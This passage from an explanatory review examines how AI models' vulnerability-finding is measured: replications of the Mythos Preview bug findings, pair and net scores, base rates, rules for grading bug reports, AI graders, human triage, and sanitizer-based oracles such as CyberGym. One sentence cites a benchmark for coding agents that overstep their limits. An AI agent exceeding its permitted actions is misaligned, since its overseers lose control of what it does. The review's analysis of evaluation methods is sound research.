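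Anthropic's own method was between an open search and a narrow selection. Each agent got the whole project's source code, a running copy of the program, and a short request to find a vulnerability. To keep the agents from all finding the same bugs, the researchers asked each one to focus on a different file. A model had first rated the files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs, and the agents started with the highest-rated files. At the end, another agent reviewed the reports and removed the unimportant ones.

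The search of OpenBSD took about a thousand runs, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old bug. The run that found this bug cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. The fair price of the bug is therefore closer to its share of the cost of the whole search.

Everyone in the dispute had a commercial interest in it. Anthropic benefits if its model looks exceptional. AISLE runs a system that finds and patches vulnerabilities with models from many companies, and it argued that the system matters more than the model. Semgrep sells code-scanning tools, and it concluded that models work better when conventional software first selects the code for them. Its later comparison, *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos*, includes Semgrep's own scaffold. Vidoc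 Security, which sells vulnerability detection, ended its report with an advertisement for its product. These interests don't make the measurements wrong, and AISLE and Semgrep published enough detail for readers to check their conclusions. The tests cover only a handful of bugs, whereas Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) compiles the wider public evidence about Anthropic's model.

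### Showing the model only the function

AISLE published first, within two days of the announcement. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort describes giving eight small or inexpensive models the vulnerable FreeBSD function and telling them what it does and which of its data comes from the network. Each model got one request and had no tools. All eight detected the bug, including one that uses 3.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) at a time, far fewer than the leading models.

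The OpenBSD bug was much harder. Only one of the eight models, GPT-OSS-120b, gave the full explanation, and a second gave part of it. Qwen3 32B correctly rated the FreeBSD bug as critical but called the OpenBSD code robust. The prompt here also gave the models a hint about the kind of behaviour to consider.

Many readers heard about AISLE's result without its conditions. Schneier wrote in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that AISLE had replicated many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller, cheaper models, and he took this as a reason to doubt how much of an advance Mythos Preview was. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* explained that the models had received code snippets, but its headline described them as hunting the same bugs. A commenter in a Hacker News thread with johnfn objected that AISLE had located the bug for the models and removed most of the other code, since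 the FreeBSD prompt contained background and only 27 lines of the function.

Fort had acknowledged much of this in the post, calling the models' performance an upper bound on what they would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. Fort also defended the test by arguing that a well-designed scaffold would narrow the code down in the same way before asking the model. That defence works only if the model can also avoid flagging all the other functions the scaffold would show it.

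AISLE's follow-up test suggests that most of these models can't. After a reader reported that one of them still saw a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD function, AISLE ran six models three times each on both versions. They flagged the vulnerable version in all 18 runs but cleared the repaired one in only 6. Three models never cleared it, a fourth did so once, and only GPT-OSS-120b always did. The first four answered "vulnerable" in all or nearly all of their runs on both versions, so their success on the original bug is weak evidence that they understood it. Repaired functions are an unusually hard test, and the false-alarm rate on ordinary code is probably lower. But across tens of thousands of functions, even a much lower rate would produce so many false alarms that the real finding would be hard to pick out.

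AISLE's first experiment therefore shows that cheap models can recognise the FreeBSD bug when given the code that contains it, but not that they could have found it on their own.

### The same bugs in a whole file

In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep ran five models eight times each on the OpenBSD and FreeBSD bugs, first with the entire file and then with only the vulnerable function. It gave the models a generic request to find the vulnerability. Semgrep counted how many of the OpenBSD bug's three components each answer identified, and checked whether answers about the FreeBSD bug described its mechanism.

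The table shows how many of the eight runs ranked the right function first and also identified at least two OpenBSD components or the FreeBSD mechanism. The counts come from Semgrep's run-by-run results, which sometimes differ slightly from its summary totals.

| Model | OpenBSD, whole file | OpenBSD, function | FreeBSD, whole file | FreeBSD, function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 |
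| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 1 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

For the first three models combined, successes rise from 1 to 23 out of 24 runs on the OpenBSD bug, and from 2 to 22 on the FreeBSD bug. The models, the bugs and the basic request stayed the same. DeepSeek R1 succeeded five times on the OpenBSD function. In another run it described all three components but concluded that the code was safe, so that run didn't count as a success.

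Requiring an explanation is important in this comparison because a model that sees only one function will almost always name the right one. Its answer is therefore little evidence that it found the vulnerability, unlike a correct answer in the whole-file test. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the FreeBSD function in all eight runs when it saw only that function, but never explained how the vulnerability worked.

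The whole-file scores also depend on how strict the grader is. Opus 4.6 mentioned the right FreeBSD function in seven of its eight whole-file runs but named a different bug first, so it scores zero in the table. A grader that accepted any correct item in a list would have given it seven out of eight. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD bug in all eight whole-file runs under either rule.

Semgrep's results don't fully support its conclusion that none of the five models could find the two bugs without extremely revealing hints. Given only the function, Opus 4.6 named at least two of the three components of the OpenBSD bug in all eight runs, though it named all three only once. The conclusion holds if a success must include every component, or if choosing the function for the model counts as an extremely revealing hint. The second reading is reasonable, but it makes the finding about searching for the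 bugs rather than understanding them.

Semgrep's whole-file test follows Anthropic's method less closely than Semgrep says. Both pointed the model at one file at a time, but Anthropic's agents could read the rest of the project, run the program and test their suspicions. They also had far more attempts across the codebase. A model that finds a bug in one run out of ten has a 43% chance of missing it eight times in a row. Semgrep's zeros therefore show that these models are unreliable when given a file and a simple request, but not what they would find in Anthropic's set-up.

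### Letting the model divide the file

A model can narrow the search from a file to a function without hints from someone who knows the answer. In Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the company chose the file, and the model under test planned how to split it into chunks. A separate agent examined each chunk and could open other files in the repository to check possible bugs. The plan for the FreeBSD file had 42 chunks, one of which was the vulnerable function.

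Vidoc Security ran Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 three times each on bugs from five projects. Both models found the FreeBSD bug and a bug in Botan, a cryptography library, in every run. Both had only partial success on bugs in FFmpeg, which processes video, and wolfSSL, another cryptography library. On the OpenBSD bug, Opus 4.6 succeeded in all three runs and GPT-5.4 in none.

Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD bug in all eight of Semgrep's runs, when it read the whole file, but found it in all three of Vidoc Security's, when it worked through the file in chunks. Vidoc Security also changed the model's access to other files, which may account for some of the difference, but the simplest explanation is that the model reads a short passage more carefully than a long one. Vidoc Security's result for GPT-5.4 is harder to explain, because in Semgrep's test that model identified two components in seven of eight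 runs with the function alone. The chunks in Vidoc Security's test may have split the relevant code differently, or the grading may have been stricter. With three runs, chance could also have played a part.

In this test, nobody told the model which lines mattered, but people who knew where the bug was had picked the file. Vidoc Security also doesn't say how many false alarms the model raised. In each FreeBSD run, at least 41 other agents examined code with no listed bug, and they could have reported nothing or dozens of nonexistent flaws. The company put the cost at under $30 per file. At close to that price, scanning the roughly 35,000 files in the FreeBSD kernel would cost about a million dollars, so somebody would still have to choose which files to scan.

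### Scanning the whole codebase

AISLE answered its critics with a scan in which nobody chose the code. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple program that sends every file in a codebase to a cheap model. The model first writes background notes on the file, a task AISLE's staff had done for the first experiment. It then looks for bugs and reviews its findings in several rounds to discard the weak ones.

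Before the full scan, AISLE tested this program on the original and repaired versions of the file that contained the known FreeBSD bug. Three of the models had also been in the earlier test, so the results are roughly comparable.

| GPT-OSS-20b, GPT-OSS-120b and Qwen3 32B, three runs each | Flagged the bug before the repair | Correct after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Function with background written by AISLE | 9 of 9 | 5 of 9 |
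| Whole file with the scanning program | 6 of 9 | 8 of 9 |

The models missed the bug more often in the file but raised fewer false alarms about the repaired code. The rounds of review probably explain much of that improvement. The second test was also more lenient about false alarms, because a run on the repaired file counted as correct if it reported nothing related to this bug, even if it reported other problems.

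Fort argues that choosing the file gave the models no advantage, since the program analyzes each file separately and would have produced the same findings in a scan of the whole kernel. That is right about detection, but someone also has to pick out the finding for closer examination, which is hard when a scan produces so many. GPT-5.4 nano, the cheapest model in its family, scanned about 35,000 kernel files in ten hours, and hundreds of findings remained after it reviewed them. AISLE ranked these by confidence and closely examined only the top 30 to 40. The test on the known file doesn't show whether the FreeBSD bug would have ranked that high.

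The scan found new bugs. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one and prepared a fix, and the project's security team began investigating another, about 26 years old. AISLE says that scanning both the FreeBSD and OpenBSD kernels and running all its tests cost under $100. Fort says only that "a number" of the top candidates were real, so precision is unknown even for the best-ranked findings. The known-bug tests also leave out the OpenBSD bug on which the cheap models had done worst. Fort expects the simple program to miss many of the subtler flaws AISLE's main system has found.

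This scan is better evidence for AISLE's position than the first experiment because it includes the search for bugs. It shows that a cheap model can find some real, previously unknown bugs in a large, well-studied codebase, and that almost anyone can afford such a scan. It doesn't show whether the model could have found the same bugs as Mythos Preview. Testing that would require running both systems on the code from before the repairs, without choosing the files for them, and having people review equally long lists of their findings.

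## Grading verdicts and written bug reports

Evaluators can easily check a yes-or-no answer against its label, but they can combine the right and wrong answers into a score in several ways, and their choice can change which model ranks first. If the answer is a written report, they must also decide whether it describes the recorded flaw.

### The pair score

Ding and colleagues, who introduced the pair score with PrimeVul, sort a model's verdicts on each before-and-after pair into four outcomes. The model may get both versions right, flag both, clear both, or get both wrong by clearing the vulnerable version and flagging the repaired one. The pair score is the share of pairs with both verdicts right. Flipping a coin for each version would score 25% on average.

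In 2024, GPT-4 scored 12.94% on PrimeVul's pairs when Ding and colleagues asked it to reason step by step. It flagged both versions in 54.26% of pairs, cleared both in 24.47% and reversed the verdicts in 8.33%. A coin flip would score 25%, because it gives the two versions different verdicts in half of all pairs and gets half of those right. Walker calls GPT-4's result worse than flipping a coin, which is true of the score but misleading about the model. GPT-4 gave both versions the same verdict in 79% of pairs, and every such pair counts as a failure. When its two verdicts differed, they were correct 61% of the time, so it had some ability to tell the versions apart.

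A guesser's score also depends on how readily it flags code. Suppose a program flags every function with the same probability *p*, whatever the function contains. Then

Pair score = Reversed rate = *p*(1 − *p*)

This is 25% if *p* is 50%, but 16% if *p* is 80%. *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model* (Cichoń and Dmitruk, 2026) therefore subtracts the reversed rate from the pair score. The result, called the net score, averages zero for any such guesser. GPT-4's net score was 4.6 points.

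Cichoń and Dmitruk tested 68 models on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions. The table shows the results for five of the models and, for comparison, two simple guessing strategies.

| | Both right (pair score) | Both flagged | Both cleared | Reversed | Net score | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 25.4% | 53.0% | 17.9% | 3.7% | 21.7 | 67% |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.7% | 44.3% | 23.7% | 11.2% | 9.5 | 59% |
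| Claude Opus 4.8 | 17.7% | 53.3% | 27.1% | 1.9% | 15.8 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.1% | 81.9% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 9.2 | 67% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 10.2% | 41.1% | 45.3% | 3.4% | 6.8 | 52% |
| Coin flips | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 0 | 50% |
| Always "vulnerable" | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 | 67% |

The coin beats 65 of the 68 models on the pair score, for the same reason it beat GPT-4. For 64 of the models, the two verdicts in a pair agreed more often than independent judgments would have. The models seem to respond mainly to the code the two versions share. For 37 models, the net score was too close to zero to rule out guessing at a fixed rate.

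On this kind of test, a high F1 mostly indicates that a model flags a lot of code. GPT-5.2 ties for the best F1 in the table with the program that always answers "vulnerable", and GPT-5.2 flagged both versions in 82% of pairs. Across seven models and six sets of pairs, F1 correlated at 0.86 with the share of pairs in which the model flagged both versions, but at only 0.16 with the pair score.

The pair score can mislead too. Qwen3-8B, a small model, has a higher pair score than Claude Opus 4.8 but reverses about six times as many pairs. Its net score is lower, which suggests that more of its successes were luck.

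The seven models that Cichoń and Dmitruk ran on every benchmark scored between 7% and 18% on PrimeVul's own pairs, hardly better than GPT-4 two years earlier. The test itself may partly explain these low scores. Some pairs don't contain enough information to settle them from the function alone, and a model fails a pair if it flags the repaired function because of a second, genuine flaw. Nobody has measured how well people do on these pairs. All the models also received the same prompt, and a different one might have produced different scores.

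*TREAT* (2025), a framework for testing code models, uses a variant of the test that shows the model both versions at once and asks for a label for each. The model can then compare the versions to see what changed, but it may also be able to guess the labels from their lengths. In Cichoń and Dmitruk's pairs, the repaired version was longer 87.5% of the time, because most repairs add code. A model that always labelled the shorter version vulnerable would get those pairs right without analysing the code.

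Evaluators can also misread a verdict. Cichoń and Dmitruk told the models being tested to begin with a verdict line, which a simple program extracted. They then had three AI models read the full answers and report the verdict in each. The two methods gave most models nearly the same pair score, but one of the AI readers often mistook "not vulnerable" for "vulnerable", which cut GPT-5.2's score from 11.1% to 6.4%. The program missed 14% of the verdicts from Ministral-3-8B because that model sometimes put asterisks around the word "vulnerable". A more tolerant program raised the model's score from 8.3% to 11.4%.

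### Base rates

The base rate is the share of functions that are vulnerable. It is 50% in a set of pairs and far lower in real software, which is why the hypothetical model's precision was 67% on snippets but only 2% in a large codebase. The table shows another detector's results on two collections of 1,000 functions, including its accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right. In both collections, the detector flags 60% of the vulnerable functions and 20% of the others.

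| | Half are vulnerable | One in a hundred is vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable functions flagged | 300 of 500 | 6 of 10 |
| Sound functions flagged | 100 of 500 | 198 of 990 |
| Precision | 75% | 3% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 80% |

To keep 75% precision in the second collection, the detector could flag only two of the 990 sound functions, a false-alarm rate of 0.2% instead of 20%.

Accuracy rises between the columns even though the detector's reports become almost useless. A program that called everything safe would be even more accurate, at 99% in the second collection. Always answering "safe" also scores well on real datasets. In the benchmark that Zhang and Chen released after their audit, it gives an accuracy of 97.04%, because only 2.96% of the functions are vulnerable.

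Ding and colleagues proposed a stricter measure, the share of vulnerabilities a detector misses when false alarms are limited to 0.5% of the safe functions. StarCoder2, trained and tested on PrimeVul, had an accuracy of 97.0% but missed 90% of the vulnerabilities under this limit. A program that called every function safe would have had an accuracy of 97.3% on the same test set.

The right balance between missed flaws and false alarms depends on what each one costs. F1 gives precision and recall equal weight. *RealVuln* instead ranks scanners by F3, a version of the formula that gives recall nine times the weight of precision:

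F3 = 10 × Precision × Recall / (9 × Precision + Recall)

Under F3, a scanner with 90% recall and 30% precision scores 75%, and one with 40% recall and 90% precision scores 42%. Under F1, the second scanner wins by 55% to 45%. The same reversal happens at the top of *RealVuln*'s ranking, where the scanner Kolega.Dev leads Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 73.0 to 51.7 on F3 but trails it by 52.4 to 60.9 on F1.

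*RealVuln* justifies F3 by arguing that an attacker needs only one undetected flaw, whereas a false alarm takes up some of an analyst's time. That is reasonable for a company with enough analysts to check every report, but less so for a volunteer project that has to ignore some reports. The company that makes Kolega.Dev discloses that it also built the benchmark. It published F1 alongside F3 and released its data, so readers can choose their own weights for missed flaws and false alarms.

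### Four rules for matching a report to a flaw

A written report contains more information than a verdict, but it is harder to grade. Sun and colleagues distinguish four rules that benchmarks use to decide whether a report describes the recorded flaw. The rules are easiest to compare using ChainVul's example, the C function that uses a block of memory without checking that it received one. The version below uses simplified names.

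```c
data = ctx->data;              /* may be NULL */
list = get_memory(length);     /* may be NULL */
...
print(list[i], data->group);   /* uses both */
```

`NULL` is an address that points to nothing, and a program that tries to use it normally crashes. The recorded flaw is that `list` may be `NULL`, because the helper function `get_memory` sometimes returns `NULL`. The repair makes the calling function stop when that happens, but it leaves the same mistake with `data` in place. Suppose a model reports only that `data` may be `NULL`.

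| Rule | A report counts if it | The report about `data` |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | concludes that the code is vulnerable | Counts |
| Location | names the right file, function or line | Counts, since the last line uses both |
| Category | names the right type of flaw, usually by CWE | Counts, since both are null-pointer flaws |
| Reasoning | follows the recorded explanation of the flaw | Does not count |

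Three of the rules credit the model with finding the recorded flaw even though it found a different one. Requiring both the right location and the right category doesn't prevent this error, because the report about `data` matches on both. *RealVuln* uses such a combination, requiring a finding to name the right file, a line within ten lines of the recorded flaw, and one of several acceptable CWEs.

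The reasoning rule rejects the report about `data`, but it can also reject correct reports. One model might trace the `NULL` from the helper function to the line that uses it, while another might start at that line and work backwards. Both have found the recorded flaw, but a grader who requires the recorded order of steps will accept only one.

The category rule also accepts some wrong explanations and rejects some correct ones. *VULPO* (2025), a study of how to train models for vulnerability detection, found that 14.3% of 1,907 answers with the correct CWE gave a wrong or unrelated cause. It also describes many answers that explained the flaw correctly but named a different CWE than the one on record. *RealVuln*'s lists of acceptable CWEs reduce the second kind of error, because the person who labels a flaw can write down every reasonable category in advance.

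Several recent benchmarks now judge the stated cause of the flaw. *From SFT to RL* (2026) marks an answer incorrect if it correctly calls the code vulnerable but gives the wrong cause. *DREA* (2026) reports a "Lucky Hit Rate" for right verdicts with wrong reasoning. Both would withhold credit for the report about `data`, and *DREA* explicitly counts a plausible but different flaw as wrong.

### Root-cause chains

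ChainVul tries to define the cause precisely enough to reject other flaws without prescribing one line of reasoning. For each of its 1,000 vulnerabilities, it records a root-cause chain, which consists of the statements involved in the flaw and the conditions that trigger it. The chain for the example has three conditions:

1. `get_memory` returns `NULL`.
2. The function stores that result in `list`.
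3. The function uses `list`, at either of two places in the full code.

A report matches if it cites the key statements and its description meets all the conditions, in any order. The report about `data` fails because it never mentions the memory request. The check on key statements may be too strict. The key statements in this chain include both places where the function uses `list`, so a grader who applied the check literally would reject a report that named only one, even though the third condition accepts either.

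Sun and colleagues drew their samples from MegaVul, a collection of CVE records. They kept 2,129 records whose code was on GitHub in a repository of under 200 megabytes and whose reference pages were all still accessible, then selected 1,000 at random. A language model summarised the reference pages for each flaw. It also used a code-analysis tool, starting from the repaired lines, to find the other statements involved. A separate check discarded any statement that did not appear word for word in the source code.

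Three people then examined 100 randomly chosen chains. Before seeing each chain, they marked the key statements themselves, and the chains contained 87.8% of the statements they had marked. They judged the conditions correct for 98 of the 100 flaws, but they could see the chain while judging, which may have made them more likely to agree with it.

To test the grading, Sun and colleagues had people judge whether each of 400 reports from four models described the recorded flaw. They compared these judgments with those of GPT-5.5, which graded the same reports against the chains, and with a baseline that accepted every report. The last column of the table, calculated from their figures, gives the agreement for a grader that rejected every report.

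| Model that wrote the reports | Accept every report | Root-cause chains | Reject every report |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 58% | 78% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without reasoning | 56% | 66% | 44% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with reasoning | 40% | 73% | 60% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 35% | 73% | 65% |

Sun and colleagues put the improvement at around 30%, but the four gains over the baseline average 25 points. The baseline is also very weak because it accepts every report, so its agreement with people equals the share of reports that were right. Most of Qwen3.5-27B's reports were wrong, and a grader that rejected all of them would have come within eight points of the chains. The average gain is 13 points when the chains are compared with either accepting every report or rejecting every report, whichever does better for each model. The study doesn't compare the chains with the location or category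 rules on these reports, though that would have been a more useful test.

The chains still produced the wrong grade for 22% to 34% of each model's reports, but the four models ranked in the same order whether people or GPT-5.5 did the grading. The method therefore seems good enough to rank models whose scores are far apart, but an individual F1 score based on it may be substantially wrong.

### Pair scores for explanations

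Evaluators can calculate a pair score from matched reports instead of verdicts. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) does this for Creed, a detection method that has a model identify the programmer's assumptions and ask when they would fail. Creed gets a pair right if it reports the recorded flaw in the vulnerable version but not in the repaired one. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its model, Creed got 33 of 50 pairs right (66%). The same model with a much simpler prompt, adapted from the original PrimeVul study, got 27 right (54%).

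These figures are several times higher than the 7% to 18% that models score on PrimeVul with yes-or-no verdicts, but the two scores measure different things. A model that reports five unrelated flaws in a repaired function fails the pair under the verdict rule but can still pass under the explanation rule. Creed reported about six findings per function (310 in 50 functions), so with yes-or-no grading it would probably have flagged most of the repaired versions too. The 50 functions were also more recent than PrimeVul's, and people had confirmed that each contained the cause of its CVE.

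To account for the extra findings, the study divides the total number of findings by the number of recorded flaws found. On average, a reviewer would have to read 7.9 of Creed's findings for each recorded flaw. The figure was 3.3 for VulTrial, in which several AI agents debate the findings and discard weak ones, but VulTrial found only 21 of the 50 flaws, compared with Creed's 39.

### AI graders

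Large evaluations produce too many answers for people to read. *Beyond True or False* (2026) tested ten models on 228 samples with two prompts each, which produced 4,560 explanations. Grading them would take a person 380 hours at five minutes each. The study instead had GPT-5 compare each explanation with a cause that human experts had verified. An explanation failed if it gave the wrong variable or check as the cause, left out an essential step, or was too general to apply to the code.

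Researchers check such a grader's reliability by having experts grade a sample of the same answers and calculating how often the two agree. In *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, the AI grader agreed with experts, who had not seen its grades, on 48 of 50 findings. *VulInstruct* (2025) reports 82% agreement between two of its researchers and GPT-5 on 50 cases, and cites 92% for GPT-4o in an earlier study. Walker's grader matched an expert on 51 of 52 judgments. These samples are small, so the agreement rates are imprecise. An observed 82% on 50 cases is compatible with a true rate from about 69% to 90%.

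Agreement can also look high because most of the decisions are easy. If experts accept ten out of 100 reports, a grader that rejects everything agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *P*o is the observed agreement and *P*e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader accepts a report, then

κ = (*P*o − *P*e) / (1 − *P*e)

For the grader that rejects everything, both *P*o and *P*e are 90%, so kappa is zero. If another grader accepts ten reports, the same number as the experts, and five of those are reports the experts accepted, it also agrees with the experts on 90 reports. But its expected agreement is 82%, so its kappa is 0.44.

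Kappa becomes unstable when one of the labels is very rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents that overstep their limits, found that an AI grader had a kappa of 0.85 on one kind of violation but slightly below zero on two others. Those two were so rare that a few disagreements lowered kappa to about zero, even though raw agreement was high. Publishing the counts of wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected reports is therefore more informative than publishing kappa or raw agreement alone.

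Scores also depend on which model does the grading. *From SFT to RL* found that judging the cause of a flaw was sounder than judging the verdict, but that the results varied with the judge. A model may also give higher grades to answers from its own family. In the ChainVul study, GPT-5.5 graded its own reports and those of three other models. The Creed study avoided this by using GPT-5.4 to grade answers from Claude. Its researchers also checked by hand every finding the grader matched to a recorded flaw, but only a sample of the unmatched ones. Creed's recall is therefore unlikely to be too high, though it could be slightly too low if the grader missed some matches.

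### Real flaws missing from the answer key

A perfect grader can still give the wrong result if the answer key is incomplete. The Creed study measured this effect by examining the first finding in each of the 50 vulnerable functions. Of these findings, 23 matched the recorded flaw. A strict rule would count the other 27 as false alarms, but the researchers investigated them and found that 14 were real vulnerabilities. Developers had already fixed 11 of these, and the researchers were preparing to disclose the other three. Counting the 14 as correct raises the precision of the first findings from 46% to 74%.

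The remaining 13 findings were wrong, ten of them because another function prevented the problem. In those ten, Creed correctly identified when the function would fail but missed that the rest of the program ruled those cases out, as a carefully written caller would for `read_score`.

The study covers only 50 functions, and its researchers judged their own system's findings, so the exact share of real flaws may not apply elsewhere. But it shows that an incomplete answer key can cause large errors, even for functions that people have chosen and checked for a benchmark. *RealVuln* counts every unmatched finding as a false positive. Its projects are teaching applications deliberately filled with flaws, so a scanner may well find some that the labellers missed.

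One response is to rename the measure. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (2026), which compares tools that look for known vulnerabilities in software components, calls an unmatched finding a "ground-truth-relative false positive". It also uses "overlap" for the share of findings that appear in the key, which most studies would call precision. These terms are clumsy but accurate, though someone still has to review the unmatched findings to learn how many are real.

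### Human triage

Security teams call this review "triage". A reviewer reads each report, checks the code, often tries to reproduce the problem and decides whether it is a vulnerability. Triage doesn't require an answer key, so evaluators can use it for open searches of real software.

Semgrep's *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025) is a detailed early example. Semgrep ran Claude Code with Sonnet 4 and Codex with o4-mini on 11 large open-source Python web applications, totaling over 800,000 lines of code. It asked the agents to look for one of six types of flaw at a time, and its researchers reviewed all 445 findings. The table shows how many were real.

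| Type of flaw | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Bypassing a login or permission check | 6 of 58 | 5 of 37 |
| Reaching another user's records by changing an identifier | 13 of 59 | 0 of 5 |
| Reading files outside the permitted folder | 5 of 36 | 8 of 17 |
| Inserting commands into a database query | 2 of 38 | 0 of 5 |
| Making the server send requests for the attacker | 8 of 65 | 8 of 23 |
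| Inserting scripts into a web page | 12 of 74 | 0 of 28 |
| All types | 46 of 330 (14%) | 21 of 115 (18%) |

Semgrep calls these percentages true positive rates, but like Anthropic's figure of the same name, they are a form of precision. Codex's slightly higher precision could easily be due to chance, and Claude Code found more than twice as many real flaws.

Results also varied widely between applications, which the totals don't show. Claude Code's best result was on access to other users' records, where 13 of 59 findings were real. Ten of those 13 came from one application, where every finding of this type was real. In the other ten applications, only three of 49 were real. Without that one application, precision for this type would have been 6% instead of 22%.

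Some of the results depend on the reviewers' decisions. The models often recommended a safer way to write a database query that was already safe, and Semgrep counted this as a false positive, although a developer might have welcomed the advice. Many of the findings about other users' records looked correct in the code and proved wrong only when Semgrep tested them on the running application, so reviewers who only read the code would have reported higher precision. The prompt also told the models that people had already reported such flaws in the code, which may have encouraged false alarms.

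The following year, precision was much higher in Anthropic's review of findings from Claude Mythos Preview. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model rated 6,202 of its findings in open-source projects as high or critical severity. By May, reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had assessed 1,752 of these, reproducing each problem and rating its severity again. They judged 1,587 of the findings valid, or 90.6%, but agreed that the severity was high or critical for only 1,094, or 62.4%. The model's precision could therefore be reported as 90.6% for finding real flaws or 62.4% for finding serious ones.

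A better model is probably the main reason for the rise from 14% to 90.6%, but the two studies differ in almost everything else. Semgrep reviewed every finding from a single run with a simple prompt. In Anthropic's study, an AI review removed weak findings before people saw them, and human reviewers had checked only part of the list.

The people who maintain the software also judge the findings, and they often rate them as less severe. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, examined Anthropic's public record of its findings about five months after the project began. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. The record listed 202 findings as fixed and 245 as withdrawn, which led Garrity to question Anthropic's figure for valid findings. The withdrawals are a reason for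 caution, but they don't give an error rate, because another 2,096 findings were still with the maintainers and a finding can be withdrawn for reasons other than being false.

Garrity describes a case in which Mythos Preview reported five findings in curl, only one of which was confirmed as a vulnerability. Three were false, and one was an ordinary bug with no effect on security. Stenberg, who leads the curl project, considers mistaking an ordinary bug for a vulnerability typical of current AI reports. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes these reports as well written and technically correct but "often wrong about security". A grader who checks only whether the described behaviour occurs would accept such a report, but a maintainer also asks whether an attacker could gain anything from it.

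Triage takes so much work that few evaluators can do it for every finding. Stenberg says each report takes hours to days to assess, and that good reports take longer than bad ones. Some projects therefore filter their findings heavily before showing them to anyone outside. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects. Precision among those 99 would reflect both the model and the checking, and would be much higher than precision among the raw findings.

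## Grading by running the program

A model can also prove that a flaw exists by supplying an input that triggers it. The evaluator runs the program on that input and an oracle checks the result, so nobody has to interpret a written report. This shows whether the input triggers a flaw, but identifying which flaw is harder.

### Two builds, four outcomes

The oracle needs a clear sign that something went wrong, and ordinary programs often don't give one. If a caller requests an entry past the end of the list, `read_score` may return stray memory and keep running. Evaluators therefore compile the program with a sanitizer, a tool that adds checks around memory operations and other risky steps. When a check fails, the program stops and prints the type of mistake and its location.

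A crash shows only that the input triggered some flaw. To check whether that flaw is the recorded one, the oracle runs the same input on two compiled versions of the program, one from before the fix commit and one from after it.

| Vulnerable build | Fixed build | Credit | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes | Does not crash | Yes | The input triggers a flaw that the fix removed |
| Crashes | Crashes | No | The input triggers another flaw, or the fix is incomplete |
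| Does not crash | Does not crash | No | The input triggers nothing the sanitizer can detect |
| Does not crash | Crashes | No | The newer code has a new flaw, or the crash is intermittent |

Without also testing on the patched build, graders would count many false successes. *From Runnable to Verifiable* (2026) examined 30 demonstrations of known vulnerabilities that came with their own checks for success. The checks reported success in 17 cases, but in 11 of these the same signal also appeared on the patched build. Some demonstrations forced a crash that would happen in any version. The checks also missed four of the ten genuine successes.

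### Where CyberGym's tasks come from

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known benchmark with this kind of oracle. The benchmark's 1,507 tasks all come from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that tests open-source projects by feeding them huge numbers of random inputs, which is called fuzzing. When an input reveals a flaw, OSS-Fuzz saves the input, alerts the developers and keeps checking whether they have fixed it. The researchers took 1,368 of the flaws from ARVO, a collection of OSS-Fuzz cases that anyone can rerun, and gathered 139 newer ones themselves.

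The saved input makes the fix commit much easier to find than it was for datasets such as BigVul. OSS-Fuzz tests each project daily, so the fix must be among the commits made in the day before a test first showed that the input no longer triggered the flaw. The researchers ran the input on these commits to find the first one where the flaw was gone, so they did not have to guess from the commit messages which change was the repair.

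The benchmark's descriptions of the flaws came from commit messages. GPT-4.1 discarded commits whose messages were too vague or covered several fixes, and rewrote the rest to describe the vulnerability without explaining how to repair it. People checked 150 of the remaining tasks and found that six lacked the information needed to locate the flaw.

The tasks cover 188 projects, mostly in C and C++. The median codebase has about 387,000 lines, and the median fix changes seven lines.

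### What the agent gets

CyberGym has four levels of difficulty, from least to most information:

- **Level 0:** the code from before the fix, with no description of the flaw.
- **Level 1:** the code and the description, which has a median length of 24 words and usually gives the flaw's type, cause and approximate location.
- **Level 2:** also the crash report from the saved input, with function names and line numbers.
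- **Level 3:** also the fix and the repaired code.

Level 1 is the main task. GPT-4.1, using the OpenHands scaffold, reproduced 3.5% of the flaws at level 0, about 9% at level 1, and more at the two higher levels.

The agent can run the vulnerable build repeatedly and revise its input after seeing the result, but it can't run the fixed build. In the original evaluation, general-purpose agents were instructed to stop as soon as the program crashed, so an agent that triggered a different flaw by accident would stop there and usually get no credit.

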